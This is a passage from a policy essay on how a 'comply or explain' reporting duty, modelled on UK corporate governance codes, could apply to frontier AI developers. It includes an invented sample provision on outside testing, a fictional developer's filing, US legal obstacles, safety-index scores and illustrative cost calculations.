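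A study of 75 companies in a single year cannot prove that concentrated ownership caused the poor explanations, because companies with a controlling shareholder may differ from others in age or industry, for example. But the Canadian evidence points the same way. Bakke and colleagues found that controlled companies were less likely to adopt all three recommended practices on women directors.

A dominant owner may also make some of a code's provisions unnecessary. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that companies with a dominant shareholder were more likely to depart from best practice but did not perform worse. An owner with a large stake has a strong incentive to watch the managers, so an independent board may add less. This is a weaker reason for departing from a code that protects people other than the owner. A controlling shareholder might keep costs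 down while neglecting small shareholders' interests or public safety.

### Whether a regulator should judge explanations

Keay is among the academics who favour more public oversight of companies' explanations. He considers whether a regulator should have the power to decide if companies really comply and if their explanations are adequate. He is concerned that the present system relies on shareholders to be careful stewards and on markets to be efficient. If most shareholders have neither the time nor the incentive to assess explanations, a regulator could assess them once for all shareholders.

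A regulator would also be less likely to overlook a weak explanation just because the company was making money. In 2003, before the profit warnings began, it could have asked Morrison why the company had no audit committee. A regulator could also demand documents that shareholders never see, and check whether a company had put its promised safeguards in place.

The FRC opposed having regulators judge explanations when the European Commission consulted on corporate governance in 2011. *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (Hamilton, 2011) reports that the FRC feared regulators would take over shareholders' right to decide whether an explanation was acceptable. It also thought that each market first needed a clear consensus on what counted as an explanation. Official decisions could easily become rules. If a regulator repeatedly rejected extensions of more than two years for a chair, companies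 would treat two years as the legal maximum. They would then write their explanations for the regulator, and might choose an unsuitable arrangement because the regulator had accepted it elsewhere.

Defenders of the existing system can also point to changes in practice. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) credits the Code with making fully independent audit committees the norm in Britain well before EU law required listed companies to have an audit committee with at least one independent member. This is evidence that companies adopted the recommendation, but not that investors examined the reasons given by companies that did not.

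Another possibility is to make some provisions compulsory. For each provision, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared how many departures had a specific explanation with how many had none. They reasoned that flexibility had little value where companies rarely gave a specific reason for using it. Two provisions that did badly on this test recommended a minimum share of non-executive directors and a majority of independent directors among them. At least 95% of companies already complied with each in 2004, so a binding rule would have affected few of them. MacNeil and Li go further, concluding that the whole Code could become part of ordinary company law.

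A regulator could also enforce the quality of explanations without deciding whether a departure was justified. It could reject Aldermoor's boilerplate because it gave no circumstances, risks or dates, and it could fine the company if the promised reviews of the chair never took place. Shareholders would still decide whether the chair should stay until 2028. The distinction would be harder to maintain if the regulator had to decide whether a reason was "convincing", as the FRC's guidance recommends. If it found a two-year extension unconvincing because one year would have been enough, it would be making the decision that the Code leaves to shareholders.

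## How a comply-or-explain duty could be written for frontier AI

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a comply-or-explain duty on frontier developers under that name. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) uses the phrase, but for the idea that autonomous AI systems need tools to explain their own departures from a policy. The closest published idea is in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and outside experts, including cases in which a developer's safety procedures failed or the developer never adopted them. It does not propose a common code for developers to report against.

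Other proposals would go further than comply or explain. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US government to hold every large developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards, which a developer could not avoid by explaining why it had not met them.

The design below is therefore an illustration. It combines parts of existing rules, and its sample provision and filing are invented.

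### Who must report

An AI rule could copy the UK's test and cover companies listed on a stock exchange. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years. SpaceX, which operates the chatbot Grok, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to list, which is true only if the term excludes companies with other large businesses.

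If the duty applied to listed companies, it would cover Anthropic but exempt its closest competitor, OpenAI, which is still private. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). It has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and could stay exempt by postponing again. The duty would also cover thousands of listed companies that have never trained a model.

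Listing is a sensible test when shareholders judge the explanations, but Anthropic's outside shareholders have little power to act on those judgements. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

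A better test would be based on what a company builds and how large it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a frontier AI statute should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *AI for All*, a 2024 British paper, also favours regulating companies at the forefront of development. The computing and revenue thresholds in the American state laws are a reasonable starting point.

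The revenue threshold protects universities and small companies, but it also exempts a new laboratory that has raised several billion dollars and not yet sold anything. A drafter could fix this by covering any developer that passes the computing threshold and has either $500 million in revenue or $500 million in annual spending on research and computing. The figures should include the whole corporate group, since otherwise SpaceX or Alphabet could move its training into a subsidiary with no revenue.

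Computing thresholds also go out of date. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, a regulator will need the authority to lower the threshold. The duty should apply to any developer that offers its models in the country, because few countries have a frontier developer of their own.

### A British precedent for private companies

Britain already requires large private companies that follow no governance code to explain why. This requirement, in the Companies (Miscellaneous Reporting) Regulations 2018, applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with a turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion. Listed companies that already publish a governance statement are exempt.

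The regulations' text, *Statement of Corporate Governance Arrangements* (2019), requires directors to state which governance code the company applied, if any, and how. If the company departed from that code, they must say where and why. If it applied no code, they must explain that decision and describe the arrangements it used instead. An unlisted company must also put the statement on a free public website.

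This last choice is the closest existing parallel to a duty on non-signatories. Under a similar AI rule, Microsoft would have had to explain why it did not sign the White House Accord, and Google why it did not sign the Paris Call. But the regulations let each company choose its code, so a developer under such a rule could pick the least demanding one and truthfully report that it had followed all of it.

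Many companies choose the Wates Principles, which an industry group chaired by the builder James Wates published in December 2018. The six principles, as Lee (2025), in *FRC Review Of Corporate Governance Reporting By Large Private Companies*, summarises them, cover:

- a clear purpose and strong leadership;
- a board with an effective mix of skills, experience and independence;
- directors who act with integrity;
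- innovation and the management of risk;
- pay that supports long-term success;
- good relations with employees, customers and others with a stake in the company.

The FRC calls this approach "apply and explain". A company that adopts the Wates Principles describes in its own words how it applies each one. The Principles contain no detailed provisions, so a reader cannot count a company's departures.

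The number of companies using the Principles has grown, but their share has fallen. In 2019/20, 348 companies used them, about 45% of those the regulations covered, according to ICAEW's *Corporates hold true to Wates Principles in governance reports*. Two years later 547 did, or 30% of a much larger group of 1,815.

The quality of their reports was mixed. Hinks (2024), in *Wates Principles disclosures improve—but raise ‘concern’*, reported that Essex University researchers found an "over-reliance" on boilerplate, with similar statements from different companies and from the same company in different years. Wates said in the FRC's *Large private companies continue to favour Wates Principles* (2024) that boilerplate "remains a primary concern", even though reporting had improved.

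The FRC's latest review, published on 3 December 2025, found generally strong reporting on risk management and stakeholder relations, but weaker reporting on purpose, board composition and pay (FRC, 2025). The review gives only a rough idea of overall quality. It was limited in scope and relied on stakeholders' comments on a sample of disclosures, according to ICAEW's *FRC Wates Principles report* (2025).

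An AI rule could cover private companies and leave them free to reject the code, as Britain's 2018 regulations do, while making every company report on the same provisions, as the British listing rule does.

Under the regulations, a company past its first financial year normally has to meet the size test for two years in a row before it must report. That delay would not suit AI, because a developer could release several models in that time. An AI duty should start as soon as a developer crosses the threshold.

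### Which code to use

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice is the obvious candidate for the code developers would report against, because several have signed it and parts of it are specific. But an American legislature may not want to require reports against a European text, especially one that the EU could later change. The White House Accord would be more acceptable in Washington, but it has too little detail.

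A legislature could instead appoint a public body, like Britain's FRC, to write a code. The body should consult developers, who know which tests are practical, but it shouldn't let them control the text, because they could leave out whatever they don't already do.

The statute should also specify which version of the code applies. If it referred to a private group's code "as amended", the group could change every developer's legal duties without a public decision. A regulator could adopt each new version after consultation and give developers perhaps six months to prepare.

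### Turning a commitment into a provision

A company's departure from a provision is visible only if the provision is specific. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would carry out internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing) in areas such as misuse and national security. The commitment had no rules on who counted as an external tester, how long testers would have, or whether they had to finish before release. A company could therefore claim to have kept the commitment after giving one consultant an afternoon with an early version of its model.

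*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company protected its weights badly or that it protected them well and published nothing. Under a comply-or-explain duty, a company reporting on a specific weight-security provision would have to say which was true.

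OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a company and its critics disagree about what a rule requires, they can't agree on whether the company has departed from it.

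The red-teaming commitment could become this provision, numbered 7 for the example:

> **Provision 7.** Before releasing a new model:
>
> (a) the developer has an outside organisation, in which it has no financial interest, test the model's ability to assist with biological weapons and with cyberattacks;
>
> (b) the testers have at least twenty business days with the version that the developer will release;
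>
> (c) the testers can also examine the model with its safeguards switched off;
>
> (d) on the day of release, the developer publishes the testers' names, their dates of access and a summary of their findings.

A developer can answer yes or no to each part, and an outsider with access to the records can check most of the answers. The twenty-day period comes from the EU Code. Words such as "appropriate" or "where relevant" would undermine the provision, because a developer could decide that no test was appropriate and report full compliance.

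Because Provision 7 is detailed, it could become obsolete if testers find a better method. As in the UK Code, a broader principle could sit above the provision, for example that a developer should have its view of a model's dangers independently challenged. A company using a better method could then depart from the provision and explain how it still meets the principle. *From Principles to Rules (2024)*, which compares broad principles with specific rules for frontier AI, noted that American officials were expected to be quite specific about what developers had to report under President Biden's 2023 executive order.

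### Annual reports and release reports

The UK rule requires one report a year, which is too slow for a provision about releases. If a developer released a model in January 2027 without outside testing and published its annual report in March 2028, the public would learn of the departure fourteen months later, and by then the developer might have withdrawn the model.

A developer should therefore report on Provision 7 on the day it releases each model. California already requires a public report with every new frontier model, so the developer could report on Provision 7 there. An annual report would still suit provisions about permanent arrangements, such as whether the board has a safety committee.

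Release reports would miss models that developers use only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own research with little outside oversight. It recommends disclosing information about these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, partly in public and partly in private reports to regulators. A comply-or-explain rule could require a third report when a developer starts using a new model widely among its own staff.

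| Occasion | Provisions to report on |
|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Testing, safeguards and publication of results |
| Start of wide internal use | Testing, monitoring and limits on what the model can access |
| End of the financial year | Board oversight, security, staff reporting channels and progress on earlier promises |

The rule would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers often improve a model without changing its name, and could avoid reporting by calling every change an update. The definition could include any update that raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by more than a specified amount or gives it new access to outside systems.

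### Public reasons and a confidential annex

Some explanations would help attackers if a developer published them in full. Suppose outside testers find a way to make a model write working malware, and the developer releases the model with only a partial fix. The public should know that the fix is partial, but not how to get around it.

Kolt and colleagues divide information in a similar way. Under their plan, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds its models. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that share their own such information. They concede that the categories overlap, because a training method that makes a model safer may also be a commercial secret.

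Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their safety frameworks with "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". A comply-or-explain rule should allow less redaction of a developer's reasons for departing from a provision. The developer could put technical details in a confidential annex for the regulator, but its public entry would have to state which provision it departed from, the main reason, what it did instead and what kind of information the annex contains.

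The regulator should be able to move a developer's reason from the annex to the public entry if publishing it would be embarrassing but not dangerous. For example, if a developer shortened a test because a rival was about to release a model, publishing that fact would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Signatures, outside checks and false statements

A named director should sign each report to confirm that they have made reasonable enquiries and believe the facts are accurate. The director would not have to promise that the model is safe. Engineers would have a reason to keep good records, because the director would want to see them before signing.

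A signed statement can still be false, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. It argues for much more rigorous outside audits. The auditor of a comply-or-explain report could start with recorded facts, such as the dates when testers had access, and would not have to judge whether the developer's reasons were good.

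Even this limited check would need qualified auditors, who may be scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law and found that most of what such a law would need did not yet exist, including methods of measurement and institutions to assess developers. A statute could introduce outside checks a year or two after the first reports, but this might mean relying on unaudited claims until then.

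The law should treat facts and opinions differently. "The testers had eight business days" is either true or false, but "We believe eight days was enough" is an opinion, which may be honest even if it later turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it is mistaken, but can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Under the same approach, Marrick, the invented developer in the next example, could be liable if it said eight days was enough after its testers had told it otherwise.

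A developer should be able to correct an honest mistake promptly without a penalty, but should face a substantial fine for a knowing or reckless falsehood. The 2018 regulations are a poor model. They make it an offence for officers to leave the statement off the company's website, but the maximum fine is level 3 on the standard scale, which is £1,000 in England and Wales.

The AI rule would need its own penalty, because existing law would treat developers unequally. Now that Anthropic is listed, a false report from it could lead to claims from a very large number of shareholders, while OpenAI has far fewer investors who could sue.

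### A worked filing

Marrick released its model Marrick 4 on Monday 14 June 2027. Marrick had departed from two parts of Provision 7 and filed this entry the same day.

| Item | Marrick's entry |
|---|---|
| 7(a) Outside testing | Departed in part. Outside testers examined cyberattacks but not biological weapons. |
| 7(b) Twenty business days | Departed. The testers had eight, from 2 to 11 June. |
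| 7(c) Access without safeguards | Followed. |
| 7(d) Publication | Followed. The testers' names, dates and findings are on our website. |
| Reasons | The laboratory that was going to run the biology tests withdrew on 20 May, and we could not find a replacement before August. We finished the final version on 2 June and had promised customers a June release. |
| Risks and alternative | Our own team ran the biology tests and may have missed dangers that specialists would find. Until an outside laboratory has tested the model, only customers we have vetted can use it for advanced biology. |
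| Date for compliance | An outside laboratory will finish the biology tests by 30 September 2027. |
| Decision | The board's safety committee approved the release on 10 June. The chief executive, whose bonus depends on sales, did not vote. |
| Confidential annex | Technical details of two weaknesses that the cyber testers found. |
| Signature | The chair of the safety committee. |

Under the 2023 commitment, Marrick could have simply written that it "works with leading external experts to test its models", which would have been true.

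A reader of the actual entry could ask much better questions, such as why Marrick released the model on 14 June. Twenty business days from 2 June end by 30 June, even with an American public holiday, so Marrick could have given its testers the full time and released the model at most a day later than it had promised.

The biology tests raise other questions. Why did the laboratory withdraw, and had it objected to anything? How does Marrick keep unvetted customers from getting advanced biology answers, and has anyone outside the company tried to get around the restriction? Marrick does not say whether it fixed the two weaknesses in the annex before release.

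On 1 October anyone could check whether the biology tests had taken place. If Marrick blamed a laboratory's withdrawal again for its next model, readers would have reason to doubt that it was trying hard to find a laboratory. They could also compare Marrick's eight days with what other developers reported under the same provision.

Marrick would have complied with the law, and the law would not have stopped the release even if the outside laboratory later found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. That is a reason to ask whether this particular test should be binding.

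### The Nasdaq ruling

In the United States, a stock exchange probably could not introduce the duty through its own listing rules. Nasdaq tried a comply-or-explain rule for board diversity. It required most listed companies to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not, and to publish statistics about their boards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve exchanges' rules, approved it in August 2021.

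On 11 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court struck down that approval by nine votes to eight, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*. The SEC can approve an exchange's rule only if the rule relates to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The majority held that those purposes mainly concern fraud, manipulation, speculation and barriers to competition, and that disclosure is not a purpose in its own right. It found that the SEC had not shown a sufficient connection between board diversity and any of them. The dissenting judges would have upheld the approval, partly because Nasdaq is a private body and many investors wanted the information.

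An AI safety rule might be more closely connected to the Act, because a serious accident could destroy much of a developer's value, and false claims about testing could mislead people who buy its shares. But the main aim of the duty would be to protect the public, and a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could find that aim outside the Act.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But a company can challenge an SEC order in the circuit where it is based, and SpaceX is based in Texas.

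The decision concerned the limits of one statute and did not hold that comply or explain is unconstitutional. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new statute, and a state could use its own powers. A separate statute is therefore a better choice than a listing rule, which would not cover OpenAI anyway.

### Compelled speech

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient towards laws that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Laws that compel other speech may face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must prove that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

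In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with them. The law did not tell platforms which policy to adopt, but the court found that this part of it probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on politically controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce that part.

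The ruling is a problem for comply or explain, which also leaves a company free to choose its policy but makes it talk about that choice. The same court's August 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* may be an even closer parallel. It blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material. The court objected that the state was making businesses give opinions about harmful content.

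A supporter of the AI duty could reply that the number of days a tester had with a model is a fact about a product, and that whether a model can help someone make a weapon is a technical question, unlike the definition of hate speech. This argument is strong for the "comply" half of Provision 7 but weaker for the "explain" half, because when Marrick discusses the risks of its departure, it is giving an opinion that the government requires.

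An AI statute should avoid making a developer declare its own model unsafe or unverified, because courts might not allow it. In a case about minerals from war zones, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the SEC could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo). A declaration that the developer "departed from Provision 7(b)" is more neutral.

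Courts have issued few rulings on AI disclosure. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The decision is encouraging for a duty to disclose facts about a model, but it was preliminary, and the law did not require developers to give reasons for their choices.

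In *Kohls v. Bonta*, another federal judge in California struck down a law that restricted deceptive AI-generated election material and required labels even on parody. That case concerned political speech by people who used AI, so it has less bearing on how developers report their tests.

A drafter could reduce the risk by separating the two halves of the duty. Developers would first answer the factual questions, then give reasons in their own words, which could include disagreement with the provision. The FRC's criteria, including the discussion of risks, would be guidance. If a court struck down the duty to give reasons, a severability clause would keep the factual half in force.

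This would also make evasion easier. Marrick could lawfully write "We chose to release the model on 14 June" and leave out the laboratory, the risks and the vetting of customers. If the statute required Marrick to discuss each of these, readers would learn more, but it would be more likely to persuade a court to strike the requirement down.

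## Whether the duty would change what non-signatories do

A comply-or-explain duty could tell the public a lot about developers such as Marrick without changing what any of them do. The argument that it would change their conduct has five premises:

1. The duty reaches developers that have not signed a safety code.
2. Their reports reveal real departures.
3. Some audience understands the reports and can act on them.
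4. The expected cost of departing is greater than the saving.
5. Signatories do not give up the code's practices because explaining has become acceptable.

If non-signatories have to report and do so honestly, the public at least learns which of the code's practices they leave out. Their conduct will improve only if somebody also penalizes them for leaving practices out, and signatories could cancel out the improvement by relaxing their own standards. On present evidence, the duty would probably expose many departures from the code but change conduct mainly where customers, courts or governments already care about the practice.

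### Developers abroad and open models

A legal duty has a clear advantage over a request when a company does business in the country. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, relies on requests. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, half as many as the year before. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and another that its team was too busy. None of these reasons would exempt a company that had passed a statute's thresholds.

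The duty is harder to enforce against foreign developers, because one with no customers, staff or money in the country can ignore a fine. Alibaba sells cloud services around the world and could lose business, while a laboratory that gives its models away may have none to lose. Wan and colleagues scored only three companies from outside Europe and the United States, AI21 Labs of Israel and Alibaba and DeepSeek of China, and found that none had signed any part of the EU Code.

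DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A developer can do this without charging anybody or opening an office, so a statute would have to treat publishing weights for local users as offering a model, whether or not the developer earns anything. The statute could also let large cloud companies host a new frontier model only if its developer has filed a report. This condition would be easy to meet, since the developer could depart from every provision as long as it explained why. But a developer with no interest in the local market might not file, and users would lose access to a model that might be safe.

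A report on the day of release also comes too late for an open-weight model. If readers of Marrick's filing convince it that its biology tests were inadequate, Marrick can restrict the model further or withdraw it. A developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A developer planning an open-weight release should therefore report perhaps thirty days beforehand, while it can still act on objections.

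### What developers publish without a duty

Several groups score AI developers on what they publish about safety. The broadest study is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using public sources and a survey of companies. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and the institute averaged their grades.

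*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered only developers' written safety frameworks. It assessed twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study of the 2023 White House commitments split those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024.

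| Study | What it scores | Companies | Typical score | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices | 9 | Average of 1.27 out of 4.3 | Anthropic 2.66, Mistral 0.33 |
| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Public disclosure | 13 | Average of 41 out of 100 | IBM 95, Midjourney and xAI 14 |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Commitments in safety frameworks | 12 | Median of 18% | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
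| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, August 2025 | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | Average of 53% | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |

None of these researchers audited a company's internal records, so a low score may reflect silence rather than poor practice.

Whether a company has signed a code poorly predicts its score on the AI Safety Index. Mistral signed the whole EU Code and the Paris Call and came last, while Meta refused to sign either and came fourth. Meta finished well ahead of Mistral even though the index counts signing the EU Code as one of its 37 indicators.

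Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the institute's survey. Mistral may be right about the index, because some safety practices depend on controlling who uses a model, which developers of open models do not do. Under a comply-or-explain rule, Mistral would have to say which practices did not suit it and what it did instead.

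Developers are also selective about what they publish. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of what their models could do. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits. A duty to report would be most useful for information about risks, which companies have little commercial reason to publish.

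Publicity has not produced steady improvement. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven of the eight companies in both its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the 2026 edition scored lower in 2026, although the three leaders each lost less than a tenth of a point. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had changed both the indicators and the set of companies. Seven of the nine companies in both editions of that index scored lower. The indices may still have prevented a larger decline, but nobody can measure whether they did.

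### What companies reveal when someone asks

Direct questions seem to produce more information than general promises. By the end of 2024, only 5 of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments had published anything about how they protected their model weights, compared with 8 of 13 in the 2025 transparency index. The two groups only partly overlap, but Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to new disclosures some companies made for the index.

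The previous edition had a similar effect. In 2024, the researchers put 100 questions to companies rather than looking up the answers, and each company released new information on about 17 of them on average. These companies had chosen to take part, and a company that answers only because the law requires it will probably say less. But even a short answer to a specific question can reveal a departure from the code.

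Vague answers are a greater danger. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development. An outsider often couldn't tell what the company would do, or later whether it had kept its word. A developer could write its explanations just as vaguely unless the provision called for dates and names, as Provision 7 does.

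A comply-or-explain report also needs a separate answer for provisions that do not apply. In the White House commitments, companies promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for this, but only eight made models that produced audio or images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* acknowledges that many of the others met the commitment only because it did not apply to them. If the only possible answers were "followed" and "departed", such companies would inflate the compliance rate.

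Some provisions would still be hard to check. A testing organisation can contradict a developer that misstates when the organisation had access to a model, but perhaps nobody outside the company knows whether staff monitor a model that only they use. Many British companies falsely claimed full compliance, so statements about internal monitoring deserve little trust without an audit.

### Who could act on a report

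Founders have the most power to act on a report, but they will often have already approved the departure it describes, so they usually have the least need to read it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders together hold a bare majority of the votes at their company. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. Having to publish a bad reason may embarrass a founder into changing course, but there is no direct evidence of how often this would happen.

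Business customers are a more promising audience. In the transparency index, the four companies that sold mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that also served consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants more information. The sample is small, and Amazon, one of the four, scored slightly below the average for all companies.

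Customers also care mainly about risks to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model could leak account details, or whether the developer trained it on pirated books. It has much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen.

Governments buy a lot of software and are responsible for public safety, so they could make outside testing a condition of a contract. But the department that buys a model may want fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, which has the highest score in the index, lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

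An insurer could use developers' reports to set premiums and might refuse to pay a developer that had lied in one. It has staff who can compare filings and a financial reason to do so. However, it has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It may also find it cheaper to exclude catastrophic AI risks from the policy than to study them.

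Employees can judge a report better than most outsiders, because they often know whether a test took place. They can object internally, tell a regulator or resign. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. But employees need protection to speak up. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising a company. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

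Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm, but they can make a departure from the code very expensive. In a negligence case, a published explanation could help prove that the developer knew of a safer practice and chose not to follow it. Families have already sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Proving that a particular model helped an unknown attacker build a weapon would be much harder. The risk of a lawsuit also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep its explanations vague.

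### Why shareholders may accept the danger

Shareholders may understand an explanation and still have no financial reason to object. Suppose a developer saves $40 million by skipping a test, and this adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million, so society would be better off if the developer ran the test.

Now suppose the victims could recover at most $10 billion before the developer went bankrupt. The developer's expected cost is then only $10 million, so its shareholders are $30 million better off on average without the test. A clearer report would not change this calculation, and might even reassure shareholders that management was controlling costs.

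Large index funds are a partial exception, because they also own shares in many of the companies that a serious accident would damage and so would bear some of the $100 billion. But they still have little incentive to monitor any one developer, and a fund's value reflects injuries and deaths only where these affect the companies it owns.

Some shareholders care about safety for other reasons, and a developer's reputation affects its sales. But market discipline is likely to be weakest for the dangers that matter most to the public, because the harm is rare, affects third parties and is hard to trace.

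### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. Marrick can save $40 million by departing from a provision. There is an 80% chance that outsiders notice the departure. If they do, there is a 10% chance that customers, investors or officials respond in a way that costs Marrick $300 million. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 × $300 million, or $24 million. This is less than the saving, so Marrick departs from the provision.

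The table shows how the decision changes with the two probabilities. In the first row, outsiders are assumed to have only a 10% chance of noticing if there is no duty to report.

| Situation | Chance of notice | Chance of a response if noticed | Expected cost of departing | Marrick's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10% | 20% | $6 million | Departs |
| Clear report, weak response | 80% | 10% | $24 million | Departs |
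| Clear report, stronger response | 80% | 20% | $48 million | Complies |
| Boilerplate report, stronger response | 30% | 20% | $18 million | Departs |

The duty makes a large difference in this example because it makes the departure easier to notice, but that is not enough if hardly anyone responds. Marrick complies once the chance of a response passes about 17% if the report is clear, but the chance has to exceed 44% if the report is boilerplate. A regulator would need a fine of more than $22 million to remove the advantage of boilerplate. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, would raise the expected cost of boilerplate only from $18 million to $19 million.

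So far the example has assumed that the code's practice is better than Marrick's alternative. If the alternative were equally safe and $40 million cheaper, Marrick should depart. If a good explanation reduced the chance of a response to 5%, the expected cost of departing would be $12 million, well below the $40 million saving. But if readers were 20% likely to respond to any departure, however well explained, Marrick would comply even when complying wasted money.

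Marrick could also falsely claim to comply. Suppose it had a 5% chance of being caught, and being caught would cost it $500 million in fines and lost business. Lying would then have an expected cost of $25 million, compared with $40 million for complying and $48 million for reporting the departure clearly and honestly. An outside check that doubled the chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of lying to $50 million, making compliance the cheapest choice.

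The saving could be much larger than $40 million when developers are competing to release a model first. A one-month delay for outside testing would postpone about $170 million in sales of a model that would earn $2 billion a year, and some customers might move permanently to a rival. A response strong enough to prevent a departure that saves $40 million would not prevent one that saves this much.

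Nobody has measured these probabilities for frontier developers. The leading companies' grades have barely changed despite the publicity, which may mean that their managers do not expect a poor grade to harm them much. An official report that named a departure from the code and was signed by a director could have a stronger effect, especially if customers and courts used it, but that is a guess.

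### Exits and a weaker code

A developer could not leave the reporting system, but a signatory could stop following a practice and explain why. Currently, a company that has promised to use outside testers must break that promise to stop using them. If the law treats an explained departure as acceptable, stopping may become more respectable.

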